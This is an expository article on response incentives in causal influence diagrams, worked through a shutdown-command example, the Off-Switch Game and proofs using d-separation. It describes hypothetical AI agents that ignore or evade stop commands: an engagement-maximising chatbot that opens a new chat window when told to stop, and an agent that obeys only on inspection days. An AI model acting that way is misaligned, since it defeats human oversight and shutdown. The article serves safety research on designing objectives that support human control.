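# Response incentives: which variables an optimal decision must respond to, and why this matters for safety

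## Background: a decision as part of a causal model

A variable in a decision problem has a response incentive when every optimal way of making the decision would react, in some circumstance, to a change in that variable. The idea comes from the causal analysis of agents, a line of research between statistics, decision theory and AI safety. Researchers in this field model an agent and its surroundings as one network of causes and effects, then use the network to work out what the agent has reason to do. They ask which changes in the world will change what an agent does if it maximises some objective, and whether a command to stop is one of them.

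The stop command matters because a system usually achieves more of its objective by staying switched on. A capable system may therefore have reason to ignore the command, or to keep anyone from giving it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a hypothetical future chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it, whether or not the person benefits. The chatbot can influence whether the person asks it to stop, and it can keep going when asked to stop, for instance by opening a new chat window. Working out whether such a system would obey requires a model in which "if the command had been different" has an exact meaning.

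### Structural causal models and interventions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed structural causal models, which contain two kinds of variable. Endogenous variables are the ones the modeller wants to describe, and exogenous variables stand for everything the modeller leaves out. Each endogenous variable V has a function that computes its value from its direct causes (its "parents" in the graph) and from one exogenous variable of its own. No variable can be its own direct or indirect cause. All the randomness in the model comes from a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. Given their values, written together as ε, the functions determine the value of every endogenous variable.

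Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses a lawn to illustrate the difference between observing a variable and setting it. A sprinkler is on half the time. Nine patches of grass in ten are healthy exactly when the sprinkler is on, and the tenth is healthy exactly when it is off. Someone who sees healthy grass can infer with 90% probability that the sprinkler is on. Someone who lays healthy turf learns nothing about the sprinkler, so the probability stays at 50%.

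Laying the turf is an intervention, written do(X = x). To compute its effect, the modeller replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function and the distribution over ε unchanged. X then no longer depends on its usual causes, but its effects still depend on it as before.

The value that some other variable W takes in the altered model is its potential response, written $W_x$. We can compare $W_x(\varepsilon)$ with $W(\varepsilon)$, the value W takes in the same background circumstances ε without the intervention. This comparison requires a more detailed model than a question about probabilities does, as a variation on Carey's lawn shows. In this variation, eight patches in ten need water, one thrives whatever happens and one dies whatever happens. On this lawn, as on the first, 90% of patches are healthy with the sprinkler on and 10% with it off, so an experimenter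 who only switched the sprinkler and counted could not tell the two lawns apart. But the lawns differ in whether a patch that is healthy today would be healthy if someone set the sprinkler to "on". On the second lawn it certainly would be, while on the first it would be with probability 90%, because one healthy patch in ten is a contrary one that is healthy only because its soil is dry.

The two lawns differ only in their functions. The definition of a response incentive also requires the functions, because it compares a decision with and without a change in otherwise identical circumstances. Carey notes that some statisticians distrust such comparisons because they rest on assumptions that no experiment could test. Nobody can observe the same patch both watered and dry at once. This is less of a problem for a software agent, because an engineer who has saved the inputs and the random seed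 can rerun the same decision with one input changed.

### Adding a decision

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) combines these models with influence diagrams to form causal influence diagrams. A causal influence diagram is a graph of arrows without cycles, and it has three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the agent's choices. Utility nodes hold the numbers whose sum the agent maximises, and no arrows leave them. All other variables are structure nodes. An arrow into a structure node or a utility node represents direct causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, meaning the agent observes the variable at the arrow's tail before choosing. The agent cannot observe a variable that has no link to the decision, even if that variable strongly affects the outcome.

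The diagram contains no numbers. A structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim") adds a probability distribution for the exogenous variables and a function for every node except the decisions. Decisions are deliberately left without one, because writing it in would assume the behaviour that the analysis should predict. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecture that may or may not go online, which affects attendance and, through attendance, the students' test results. If the format is a fact about the course, it has a function like any other variable, but if the lecturer chooses it, that function is what the analysis has to find. Facts about the students determine how attendance depends on the format, but not which format the lecturer will choose.

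A policy π supplies the missing function for the decision. It maps what the agent observes to one of the available decisions, and it may also use an exogenous variable of its own, which allows the agent to randomise. Adding π turns the SCIM into an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and potential responses have their usual meaning, and $D_x(\varepsilon)$ is the decision the agent would make in circumstances ε if someone set X to x. A policy's expected utility is the sum of the utility nodes, averaged over the exogenous variables. A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility.

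More than one policy can be optimal. If the agent's payoff in some situation is the same whatever it does, then policies that differ only in that situation are equally good. One optimal policy can therefore produce a behaviour that another does not, so it can be misleading to talk about what "the" optimal agent does.

The agent's policy is also fixed before the intervention occurs. Everitt, Fox and colleagues call such changes "post-policy interventions" in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group. The agent cannot revise its policy in response, but the policy may produce a different decision if the change affects something the agent observes. A stop command that arrives after training is one example. A designer who changes the reward and retrains the system, however, is posing a new decision problem, which may have different optimal policies.

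### The shutdown example

Carey and Everitt's chatbot makes two decisions, one about how to steer the conversation and one about whether to obey. In their model, shutting down is also a separate event, which can fail even if the agent tries to comply. Without these complications the problem shrinks to four variables:

- **L** is +1 if continuing is good for the human and −1 if it is bad. The probability that L = +1 is p.
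- **H** is the command. The human sees L and issues H = 1 (continue) or H = 0 (stop). The command is correct with probability q.
- **D** is the agent's decision. The agent sees H but not L, and chooses D = 1 (continue) or D = 0 (stop).
- **U** is the human's utility, U = D × L. It is 0 if the agent stops, and otherwise +1 or −1.

The graph has arrows from L to H, from H to D, and from both L and D to U. The exogenous variable for H represents a slip by the human, which turns the correct command into the wrong one with probability 1 − q. The agent has four deterministic policies: always continue, always stop, do as commanded, or do the opposite.

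Suppose the agent obeys the command, continuing is good for the human (L = +1), and the human makes no slip. Then H = 1, D = 1 and U = 1. The intervention do(H = 0) forces a stop command. The potential response of the decision, $D_{H=0}(\varepsilon)$, is then 0, and the human's utility falls to 0. L is still +1, because the intervention does not make continuing harmful. If the agent's policy were always to continue, $D_{H=0}(\varepsilon)$ would be 1, the same as without the intervention.

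Because L and H are correlated, a modeller who cared only about matching the statistics could draw the arrow from H to L instead of from L to H and choose the probabilities to fit. The two diagrams would yield identical data whatever policy the agent followed, but they would predict different effects of interventions. Changing L from outside can change the command H, and with it an obedient agent's decision, only if the arrow runs from L to H. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of diagrams to argue that the arrows have to follow real causation everywhere in the graph, including upstream of the decision.

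Finally, the model needs an objective for the agent. Let R be the agent's own payoff, the only utility node in the diagram. The human's utility U is just another feature of the world unless the designers choose to reward the agent according to it. We consider three possible objectives.

- **(a) The agent earns its payoff by continuing: R = D.** This is the chatbot that collects a reward for every minute of conversation. A single arrow enters R, from D. The agent still sees the command, but neither H nor L has any route to the payoff except through the agent's own decision.
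- **(b) The agent earns its payoff by matching the command: R = 1 if D = H, and R = 0 otherwise.** Two arrows enter R, one from D and one from H. Whether continuing is really good for the human affects the payoff only by way of the command.
- **(c) The agent receives the human's true utility: R = D × L.** Two arrows enter R, from D and from L, so that R and U are the same quantity. The command has no arrow into R. It is still connected to the payoff, because H and R have a common cause in L, which the agent cannot see.

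The chain from L through H to D is the same in all three graphs, and only the arrows into R differ. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) is a forerunner of objective (c). It models a robot that is unsure what the human wants. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, or propose its action and wait, in which case the human may switch it off. The human is a second player in that game, whereas the four-variable example models the human as a fixed rule with an error rate. This follows Carey and Everitt, who treat the command as a structure node so that their model allows any human behaviour, rational or not.

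### Where the tools come from

According to Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005), influence diagrams were invented in the mid-1970s, and one diagram replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees. The aim was to help people make better decisions. An influence diagram carries some causal information because it gives the consequences of choosing one policy or another, but it does not show what would follow from an intervention on any variable other than a decision. Pearl's causal models cover those interventions too. The statistician Philip Dawid combined the two in 2002 under the name "functional influence diagram", and the structural causal influence model (SCIM) is essentially Dawid's construction with a name closer to Pearl's. Everitt and colleagues mainly changed the purpose of the diagrams, using them to predict what a machine learning system will do, where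 decision analysts had used them to give advice.

Game theorists have their own models of agents, but Carey gives a technical reason for not using them here. In a game tree, a variable can exist on some branches and not on others, so the effect of setting it to a value may be undefined. The diagrams also have versions for several agents, which *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces from the multi-agent influence diagrams of Daphne Koller and Brian Milch to more recent "structural causal games". The single-agent form is still used, for example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

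### Predicting behaviour from an objective

This analysis doesn't require looking inside the agent. A chess player usually has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen, and we can expect the player to try without knowing whether it is a person or a program, or how it searches for moves. Carey and colleagues state the underlying assumption that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. Under this assumption, a designer can compare objectives (a), (b) and (c) before training anything, and the conclusions apply to a whole training set-up, whereas a test covers one trained model at a time. The method arguably suits AI systems better than people, since developers train AI systems on explicit objectives, while a utility function only loosely approximates a human being. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it starts from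 a given causal graph and works out which incentives are already present.

The predictions assume that the policy is optimal and that the graph is correct. A weak or half-trained system may miss an opportunity that an optimal one would take. In the working group's post, Everitt and colleagues mention that computational limits, the choice of learning algorithm and the agent's interface with its environment also affect behaviour. Designers are better placed than, for example, epidemiologists to get the graph right, because they create many of the arrows themselves. Whoever writes the reward R = D knows what enters R. The arrow from L to H is less certain, since it depends on what the human can see and is willing to say.

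Finally, a diagram shows which influences exist but not how strong they are. Under objective (c), the graph is the same whether the human gives the right command 99% of the time or only slightly more than half the time.

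## What it means that an optimal decision must respond

A stop command changes what an agent does under objective (b), which rewards matching the command, but not under objective (a), which rewards continuing. Everitt and colleagues give a definition that captures this contrast. It applies to a model with a single decision D and one of the model's structure nodes, X.

- A policy *responds* to X if there is some intervention do(X = x) and some setting ε of the exogenous variables for which $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$.
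- X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to X.

In one line, with π* standing for an optimal policy, the condition is

$$\forall \pi^* \;\, \exists x, \varepsilon : \; D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

The same policy π* produces both decisions in the comparison, because the agent chooses its policy before the intervention. Under objective (b), obeying is the only optimal policy if both commands sometimes occur, since any other policy sometimes fails to match. That policy responds to H, so H has a response incentive. Under objective (a), the only optimal policy is always to continue, which does not respond to H.

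### One circumstance is enough

The definition requires only that the decision change in one circumstance, which may be rare. Suppose an inspector visits on one day in a hundred, and the agent can see when the inspector is there. The agent earns its payoff by obeying the command on inspection days and by continuing on all other days. Every optimal policy obeys on inspection days, so the command has a response incentive. But if stop commands are equally common on both kinds of day, the agent ignores 99 out of 100 of them.

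The decision also does not have to change in the direction the human wanted. An agent rewarded for doing the opposite of what it is told responds to the command just as an obedient one does. In their post, Everitt and colleagues leave for future work a finer analysis of when an agent responds *appropriately*.

The setting ε includes any randomness in the agent's own policy. An agent that ignores the command and flips a coin will sometimes stop after a stop command and sometimes carry on. It still doesn't respond to the command, because with ε held fixed, the coin lands the same way whatever the command is.

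### Every optimal policy has to respond

The word "every" matters when several policies are equally good. Under objective (c), the agent receives the human's true utility. Suppose continuing is good for the human 90% of the time (p = 0.9) and the human gives the correct command 90% of the time (q = 0.9). An obedient agent continues when it should with probability 0.81, and continues when it shouldn't, because the human gave the wrong command, with probability 0.01. Its expected payoff is 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.80. An agent that always continues has the same expected payoff, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80.

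The two policies tie because a stop command is as likely to be a slip as a correct warning, each with probability 0.09. An agent told to stop therefore gains nothing on average by either stopping or continuing. Both policies are optimal, and because one of them ignores H, H has no response incentive. If the human's accuracy rises to 95%, obeying yields 0.85 while always continuing still yields 0.80. Obeying is now the better policy, so H has a response incentive.

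An agent may still respond to a variable when it has no response incentive to do so. The objective doesn't determine whether it will, and something else, such as the details of the training algorithm, may determine which optimal policy the agent ends up with. A designer who wants to rely on the objective alone to ensure a response needs the stronger condition that every optimal policy responds to the variable.

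The example also shows that the graph alone can't always tell us whether a response incentive exists. The models with 90% and 95% accuracy have the same arrows, but only one has the incentive. A diagram *admits* a response incentive on X if at least one model with that graph has one. The diagram for objective (c) admits one on H.

Ties can also arise when an event never happens. Suppose that under objective (b) the human never says stop. Always continuing then matches every command, so it is as good as obeying. If someone later forces a stop command from outside, the agent's objective does not guarantee that it will comply, even though the designers rewarded it only for matching commands.

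Redundant information has a similar effect. If the agent in (b) reads each command from two screens that always agree, one optimal policy looks only at the left screen and another only at the right, so neither screen has a response incentive by itself. Someone who switched only the left screen to "stop" could not count on the agent to react. A later version of the definition, from Carey, covers this case because it applies to sets of variables as well as single ones. The pair of screens has a response incentive because every optimal policy changes its decision in some circumstance if both screens change together.

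### Correlation and observation

A decision can respond to a variable without being correlated with it. Suppose that under objective (b) the human's commands are no better than coin tosses (q = 0.5). The obedient agent then continues half the time when continuing is good and half the time when it is bad, so its decision D is statistically independent of L, and records of the two would show no connection. Yet D responds to L in every circumstance. A slip reverses the command the human would otherwise have given, so changing L changes the command whether or not there is a slip, and changing the command changes the decision.

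An example in the post by Everitt and colleagues shows the reverse. Mr Jones decides each morning whether to water his lawn, and he wants green grass without wasting water. Before deciding, he sees the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived. He has reason to follow the forecast, so his decision responds to it. His decision also responds to the weather itself, which he has not yet seen, provided the forecast reflects changes in the weather.

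Mr Jones's decision does not respond to the groundwater level, even if the two are correlated. If rain raises the groundwater, he will tend to water less when it is high, but pumping it out would not change his decision, because nothing he sees depends on it. His decision also does not respond to how green the grass becomes later, because that is an effect of the decision.

Mr Jones sees whether the newspaper has arrived, but it has no bearing on the grass. On days when watering and not watering are equally good, he could use the newspaper to choose between them, and his policy might still be optimal. But he can also decide optimally while ignoring the newspaper, so he has no response incentive on it. Seeing a variable is therefore not sufficient for a response incentive. Nor is it necessary, since he has a response incentive on the weather, which he can't see.

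Carey and colleagues apply the same check to the lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer can take the number of graduate students in the class into account, and has a reason to. It would help to know whether students will fall ill, but the lecturer can't know this in advance. The lecturer does know the reviews of their latest paper, but these are irrelevant to the choice.

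### Value of information

Value of information also concerns what an agent has reason to take into account, but it compares the highest expected utility any policy can attain, $\mathcal{V}^*$, with and without an observation. An observation is *material* if removing its information link to the decision lowers $\mathcal{V}^*$. A variable has value of information if it is material once the agent can observe it, so if the agent doesn't already observe the variable, a link is added before testing. The test doesn't work for effects of the decision, because a link from an effect back to the decision would create a cycle.

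The value of an observation is how much it raises the expected payoff. In Carey's example, a player earns 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed and 0 otherwise. Seeing the coin first raises the player's expected payoff from 0.5 to 1, so the value of the observation is 0.5.

This calculation involves two decision problems, one with the observation and one without, and the agent chooses the best policy for each. A response incentive involves only one decision problem, in which the policy stays the same while the world changes. The difference matters in the shutdown example, again with p = q = 0.9.

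Under objective (b), an agent that sees the command can match it every time and get a payoff of 1. An agent that doesn't see it does best by always continuing, which matches the command 82% of the time. Seeing the command therefore raises the expected payoff by 0.18. Also knowing L, whether continuing is really good for the human, adds nothing, because the payoff depends only on whether the action matches the command. But L still has a response incentive, because if someone made continuing harmful in a case where the human makes no slip, the human would say stop and an optimal agent would stop.

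With the same numbers, objective (c) gives the opposite result. L has value of information, because an agent that knew L could continue exactly when continuing was good and get 0.9 instead of 0.8. But L has no response incentive, because one of the optimal policies is to continue regardless of what the agent observes.

This combination can also arise without a tie. Carey and colleagues mention a pilot whose altitude sensors are irreparably broken. The pilot would fly better knowing the altitude, so altitude has value of information. But if no other instrument or view depends on the altitude, a change in it can't affect the pilot's decision, so there is no response incentive.

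Both mismatches appear in an example from Everitt and colleagues, in which a university uses a model to predict applicants' future grades. In this hypothetical, race affects which high school a person attends, and the school's teaching quality affects their grades. When high school is an input to the model, race can have a response incentive, because a change in race could change the school and therefore the prediction. But race has no value of information, because it adds nothing once the school is known. If the university removes high school from the inputs, race can have value of information, because knowing it could improve the predictions, but it has no response incentive, because none of the remaining inputs depends on race.

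In the same paper, Everitt and colleagues connect value of information and response incentives through two readings of "material". An observation can be material because it provides useful information or because it influences optimal decisions. Extending the first reading to unobserved variables leads to value of information, and extending the second leads to response incentives.

The readings can differ even when the agent sees the variable. Suppose an agent has to reproduce a secret message and sees the encrypted message and the key. The message and the key are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the key is 0, the encrypted message is the same as the original, and if the key is 1, it is the opposite. Without the key the agent can only guess, so the key is material and is worth 0.5. But if someone changes the key before the encryption, the encrypted message changes too, and the agent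 decodes it with the new key and gives the same answer as before. The key's direct influence on the decision and its influence through the encrypted message cancel out, so an optimal agent needs the key but doesn't respond to it in the sense of the definition.

### How the concept developed

Ronald Howard defined value of information in 1966, and decision analysts used it to determine which facts were worth learning before a decision. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, applied it to AI systems under the name "observation incentive". In their main example, a system recommends how many calories a person should eat, with the person's fitness as its objective. The best recommendation depends on the person's physical activity, which the system can't measure. It receives a step count from a fitness tracker instead. An extended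 version adds a noisy estimate of walking distance, based only on the step count.

There is an observation incentive for physical activity and for the step count, but not for the distance estimate, because it can't add any information about the person's activity to what the step count provides. For the step count, the incentive means that the optimal recommendation may depend on it, while for physical activity, which the system doesn't observe, it means that the system could do better if it had access. Everitt and colleagues note that, in practice, such a system may infer the missing variable from what it does see, or find a way of observing it that the modeller left out, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards.

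A year later, Carey and colleagues objected that observation incentives overstate what shapes an agent's behaviour, because they include things the agent can't act on, as with the pilot whose sensors were broken. They introduced the response incentive for changes that a decision has "both ability and interest in responding to". The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues combined the two lines of work and returned to the older name for observation incentives, value of information. It kept the content of the response incentive but split the definition into two steps, so that one can also ask whether a policy responds when it isn't optimal.

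Carey's 2024 thesis treats materiality as a special case of response incentives and moves value of information to an appendix. It also allows sets of variables and replaces the intervention do(X = x) with a "soft" intervention, which gives X a new function instead of a constant, so that X can still depend on its usual causes. This doesn't change which policies respond, because in any given circumstances ε the new function gives X some value, and setting X directly to that value would have the same effect on the decision. Carey, Eric Langlois, Chris van Merwijk, Shane Legg and Tom Everitt wrote the chapter as a journal article titled *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, and in June 2025 they published a revision of the 2020 paper.

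"Responsiveness" has an older meaning in which a variable responds to the decision, rather than the decision to the variable. Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995) uses it this way. One of its examples is a smoker who can continue or quit. There are four possible states of the world: the smoker gets cancer either way, stays healthy either way, gets cancer only by continuing, or, less plausibly, gets cancer only by quitting. Cancer is responsive to the decision if the decision-maker thinks at least one of the last two states is possible.

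Heckerman and Shachter's notion of responsiveness has the same logical form as a response incentive. Both concern whether changing one thing changes another when the background circumstances are held fixed. But Heckerman and Shachter consider the effects of changing the decision, whereas a response incentive concerns how a change in the world affects the decision. Ross Shachter's *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams* (2016) later separated these ideas, using "responsiveness" for whether a choice affects another variable and "materiality" for whether observing a variable before choosing affects the choice and so improves it. A third notion is ordinary statistical dependence, assuming all decisions are optimal.

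The direction also matters for the choice of model. Decision analysts already had a type of influence diagram for "what if" questions, the Howard canonical form, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it allows such questions only about variables downstream of the decision, and the shutdown command is upstream.

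## Reading response incentives off the diagram

Checking the definition directly requires finding every optimal policy and trying every intervention on X in every circumstance. This takes a few lines of arithmetic in the four-variable shutdown example, but designers often don't know the probabilities. The arrows alone partly answer the question by showing either that no model with a given graph has a response incentive on X, or that at least one does. The test uses d-separation, a rule for deciding from a graph whether one variable could carry information about another.

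### Chains, forks and colliders

Everitt and colleagues (2019) borrow an example from Pearl in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off a house alarm, and the alarm can lead a security company to call. If the alarm can also wake a neighbour, the example contains all three patterns that d-separation depends on.

- **Chain: burglar → alarm → call.** A call is evidence of a burglar as long as nobody knows whether the alarm sounded. Once someone knows that, the call adds nothing. Observing the middle variable blocks the chain.
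- **Fork: call ← alarm → neighbour wakes.** The call and the neighbour's waking are correlated because they have a common cause. Observing the alarm blocks this path too.
- **Collider: burglar → alarm ← earthquake.** Here the rule is reversed. The path is blocked to begin with, since burglars and earthquakes have nothing to do with each other, and observing the alarm opens it. Observing an effect of the alarm, such as the call, also opens it.

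The collider is the least intuitive of the three, so here is a numerical example. Suppose burglaries and earthquakes happen independently, each on one night in a hundred, and the alarm sounds exactly when at least one of them happens. On a night when it sounds, the probability of a burglary is about 50%. If the radio then reports an earthquake, the probability falls back to 1%, because the earthquake already explains the alarm.

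A longer path can run along some arrows and against others. It is open if every three-node segment is open, and blocked otherwise. A set of observed variables Z d-separates X from Y, written X ⊥ Y | Z, if it blocks every path between them.

If Z d-separates X from Y, then X is independent of Y given Z in every probability distribution that fits the graph. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this as a theorem and credits it to Pearl. If Z leaves a path between X and Y open, then X and Y are dependent given Z for some choice of probabilities, but not necessarily for the actual ones. Similarly, the test for response incentives can rule out an incentive in every model that fits the graph, but it can only show that an incentive is possible, not that the actual model has one.

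### The test

The first step is to find out which of the agent's observations could be useful. Call one observation X and write $\mathbf{O}$ for all the others. X is *nonrequisite* if

$$X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid D, \mathbf{O},$$

where $\mathbf{U}^D$ stands for the utility nodes downstream of the decision. Other utility nodes don't count because the agent can't affect them. In words, X has no open path to any payoff the agent can influence, once we know the decision and the agent's other observations. Any other observation is *requisite*.

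The decision has to be among the known variables. Otherwise an observation could seem to predict the payoff merely because the agent acts on it.

Everitt and colleagues describe a way of doing this by hand, which leads to the following procedure:

1. Choose one observation. Mark the decision and all the other observations.
2. Start at a utility node downstream of the decision and try to walk to the chosen observation. When walking against the arrows, don't pass a marked node, but feel free to turn round at an unmarked one and walk with the arrows. When walking with the arrows, turn round only at a marked node, and don't continue past it. The observation is requisite if some walk of this kind reaches it.
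3. Repeat for every observation. Then delete the information links from all the nonrequisite ones. The graph that remains is the minimal reduction.
4. In the minimal reduction, look for a directed path from X to D, meaning a route that follows every arrow forwards.

A diagram with a single decision D admits a response incentive on a structure node X if and only if the diagram's minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to D (Everitt et al., 2021, Theorem 12). X can meet this condition without being an observation itself, as long as it affects one that could be useful.

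Carey and colleagues state the same test as three conditions, without drawing a second graph. X must lead to some observation W, the decision must lead to some utility node, and W must have an open path to that node given the decision and the other observations.

The test for useless observations is older than the concept of a response incentive. Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon proposed it in 1998, and Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson introduced the terms "nonrequisite" and "minimal reduction" in 2001. Both pairs wanted to simplify decision problems by discarding information a decision-maker could ignore.

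### The three objectives

In the shutdown example the agent observes only the command H, so D is the only marked node.

Under objective (a), which rewards continuing, the only arrow into the payoff R comes from D. A walk from R stops immediately at a marked node, and the human's utility U provides no other route because it has no arrow into R, so H is nonrequisite. Deleting the link from H to D leaves no arrow into the decision, so neither H nor L has a path to it. The command therefore has no response incentive in any model with this graph, however accurate the human is and however often continuing is harmful.

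Under objective (b), which rewards matching the command, an arrow runs directly from H to R. H is therefore requisite, so its link to D remains and the diagram admits a response incentive on H. It also admits one on L, because L → H → D is a directed path.

Objective (c) rewards the human's true utility, and the command H has no arrow into R. H is still connected to R through the fork H ← L → R, which is open because the agent can't observe L. So H is requisite, and both H and L again have directed paths to the decision.

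Now suppose the designers improve the agent in (c) by letting it see L as well, without changing its objective. L becomes a marked node when we test H, and it blocks the fork. H is then nonrequisite, and the minimal reduction contains only the link from L. An agent that already knows whether continuing is good for the human can't learn anything relevant from the command, so it has no response incentive on the command in any model with this graph.

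An extra input can also make another observation requisite. In the earlier secret-message example, the key alone is useless for guessing the message. Once the agent also sees the encrypted message, the walk goes back from the payoff to the original message, forward to the encrypted one, which is marked, and back to the key. The encrypted message is a collider, so observing it opens the path. Whether an observation is requisite therefore depends on what else the agent observes.

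### The lecture example

In Carey and colleagues' diagram of the online lecture, the format affects attendance, and both affect test results, which are the utility node. Student illness and the number of graduate students also affect attendance. The lecturer knows the number of graduate students and the reviews of their own latest paper.

The lecturer has to decide before seeing attendance, so attendance is unmarked. A walk from the test results can therefore go back through attendance to the number of graduate students, which makes that observation requisite.

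The paper reviews are nonrequisite, so we delete their link to the decision. The test treats the decision as known, and the decision is a collider between the reviews and the number of graduate students, since both have arrows into it. This opens the segment *reviews → decision ← graduate students*. If we knew that the lecturer had gone online, and how the reviews had affected their mood, we might be able to infer something about the class. But the path must continue through the number of graduate students, which the lecturer already knows, and this blocks it.

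The lecturer doesn't observe student illness or anything it affects, so it has no directed path to the decision in either graph and no response incentive. It does have value of information, because it would be requisite if the lecturer could observe it. Of the three facts, only the number of graduate students admits a response incentive.

The same steps work for a simple reinforcement learning problem. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues consider an agent that sees a state, takes an action and receives a reward that depends on the next state. The first state influences the next one, so it is requisite and admits a response incentive. The next state and the reward come after the action, so the action can't respond to them.

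Software can check larger diagrams. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) presents a free Python library for causal influence diagrams. The user lists the arrows and names the decision and utility nodes, and a function called `admits_ri` applies the criterion to any chosen variable. Objective (c) needs just four arrows: L to H, H to D, L to R and D to R. The user can then delete an arrow and run the test again to see how a design change would affect the result.

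If the user adds probabilities to the graph, the library can also find an optimal policy and compute the effects of interventions. But when several policies tie for optimal, finding one that responds to a variable isn't enough to establish a response incentive. In August 2025, the software index Ecosyste.ms listed the library's last code update as September 2023.

### Why a missing path rules out the incentive

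Suppose the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to D. To prove that there is no response incentive, Everitt and colleagues have to find one optimal policy that doesn't respond to X.

Any optimal policy π* can be turned into a policy that depends only on the requisite observations. The new policy fixes one combination of values that the nonrequisite observations can take, and always does what π* would do if they had those values. Mr Jones, for instance, could decide about his lawn every morning as he would on a day when the newspaper had arrived.

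This does not lower the agent's expected payoff. Once the decision and the requisite observations are known, the nonrequisite ones carry no information about any payoff the agent can affect. The best attainable expected payoff is therefore the same whatever values the nonrequisite observations take, and the decision that π* makes for the chosen values achieves it.

Each nonrequisite observation is useless given all the others, but the new policy ignores all of them at once. In general, observations that are useless individually in this sense may still be useful together. Each of the two screens that always agree is useless given the other, but an agent that ignored both would miss the command. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by relying on d-separation, which has an "intersection property" that probabilistic independence lacks. If the graph separates each of two observations from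 the payoff given the other, it also separates the pair from the payoff. The graph for the two screens has an open path from each screen, through the command, to the payoff, so the test counts both screens as requisite and keeps their links.

Under the new policy, nothing that X affects can influence the decision, so $D_x(\varepsilon) = D(\varepsilon)$ for every intervention and every ε. At least one optimal policy therefore does not respond to X, so X has no response incentive. This holds for any functions and probabilities that fit the graph.

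### Why a path makes the incentive possible

The proof of the other direction assumes that the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to D. By choosing functions for the nodes along the relevant paths and setting all other variables to 0, it constructs a model in which every optimal policy responds to X.

In a modified version of the secret message example, the message M and the key K are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the encrypted message is E = K × M. The agent sees E and K, chooses D, and receives the payoff R = D × M. It can always earn 1 by choosing D = K × E, because K × E = K² × M = M.

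Now allow each variable to take the value 0 as well, and intervene with do(K = 0). The encrypted message becomes 0 whatever the original message was. Nothing the agent sees depends on M any more, so for every policy

$$\mathbb{E}[M \cdot D_{K=0}] = \mathbb{E}[M] \cdot \mathbb{E}[D_{K=0}] = 0.$$

Without the intervention, an optimal policy has $\mathbb{E}[M \cdot D] = 1$. If the intervention never changed the decision, the two averages would be equal, so it must change the decision in at least one circumstance. This holds for every optimal policy, so K has a response incentive.

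In the earlier version of this example, the key had no response incentive because it could take only two values and the agent could decode the message with either. The graph is the same in this version, but the key now has a response incentive because someone can set it to a value that destroys the information.

The general construction extends this idea to paths of any length. Each fork on the open path between the observation W and the payoff gets a random sign, +1 or −1. Each collider is the product of the signs on either side of it, and the nodes in between copy what they receive. The agent can multiply W by the colliders' values to work out the sign that determines its payoff. If X lies upstream of W, it normally equals 1 and multiplies the signal on its way to W, so setting X to 0 erases the signal.

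This construction is needed because an open path guarantees only that W and the payoff are dependent in some model, and a payoff can depend on an observation that is of no use to the agent. Suppose we keep the arrows of objective (c) and change the payoff to R = D + L. A stop command then suggests that L is −1 and the payoff will be low. But continuing adds 1 to the payoff whatever L is, so the only optimal policy is to always continue. The observation has to affect which decision is best, and an open path doesn't guarantee that. Multiplying D by a hidden sign, as in R = D × M, ensures that the observation has this effect.

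Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen tried to prove the matching result for value of information in 1999. Everitt and colleagues found this gap in their proof, which relied on the payoff depending on the observation without showing that the expected payoff did. The construction for response incentives fills that gap too, because if every optimal policy depends on an observation, removing that observation must lower the attainable utility. Two other groups, both including the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim, independently proved the result for value of information in 2020.

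### What the graph leaves open

The original diagram and its minimal reduction together give three possible results.

| Directed path from X to D | What follows |
|---|---|
| None in the original diagram | No policy can respond to X |
| In the original diagram only | A policy may respond to X, but in every model at least one optimal policy doesn't |
| In the minimal reduction too | In at least one model, every optimal policy responds to X |

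The last row applies to a stop command, and its result is weaker than a designer would like because passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a response incentive. Objective (c) passes, but whether the agent has the incentive depends on how reliable the human's commands are. The test is more informative for designers who want a decision *not* to depend on something, such as an applicant's race in a grade prediction. Even when the test rules out an incentive, the trained system may still respond to that variable unless the original diagram has no path either.

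The test also gives only a yes or no answer, which Everitt, Fox and colleagues name as a limitation of graphical analysis in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. For example, an agent that earns its payoff by doing the opposite of what it is told has the same graph as the agent in (b), so the test gives the same result for both.

The graph also doesn't show how strong one incentive is relative to another. Suppose an agent gets a reward of w for continuing and 1 for matching the command. After a stop command, it gets w if it continues and 1 if it stops. If w is 0.5, an optimal agent obeys, and if w is 2, it always continues. The diagram admits a response incentive on the command in both cases. Most commercial systems presumably have mixed objectives of this kind, so a designer who relied on the graph alone could easily be misled.

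The theorem covers a single decision, but a deployed agent makes many. Everitt and colleagues suggest two ways to apply it to such an agent. An analyst can treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, but this works only for a single agent and no longer shows which of the individual decisions has the incentive. Alternatively, the analyst can hold all decisions but one fixed, which assumes that the other decisions won't adapt. That assumption is less of a problem for response incentives than for value of information, because the definition of a response incentive already keeps the policy fixed while the world changes.

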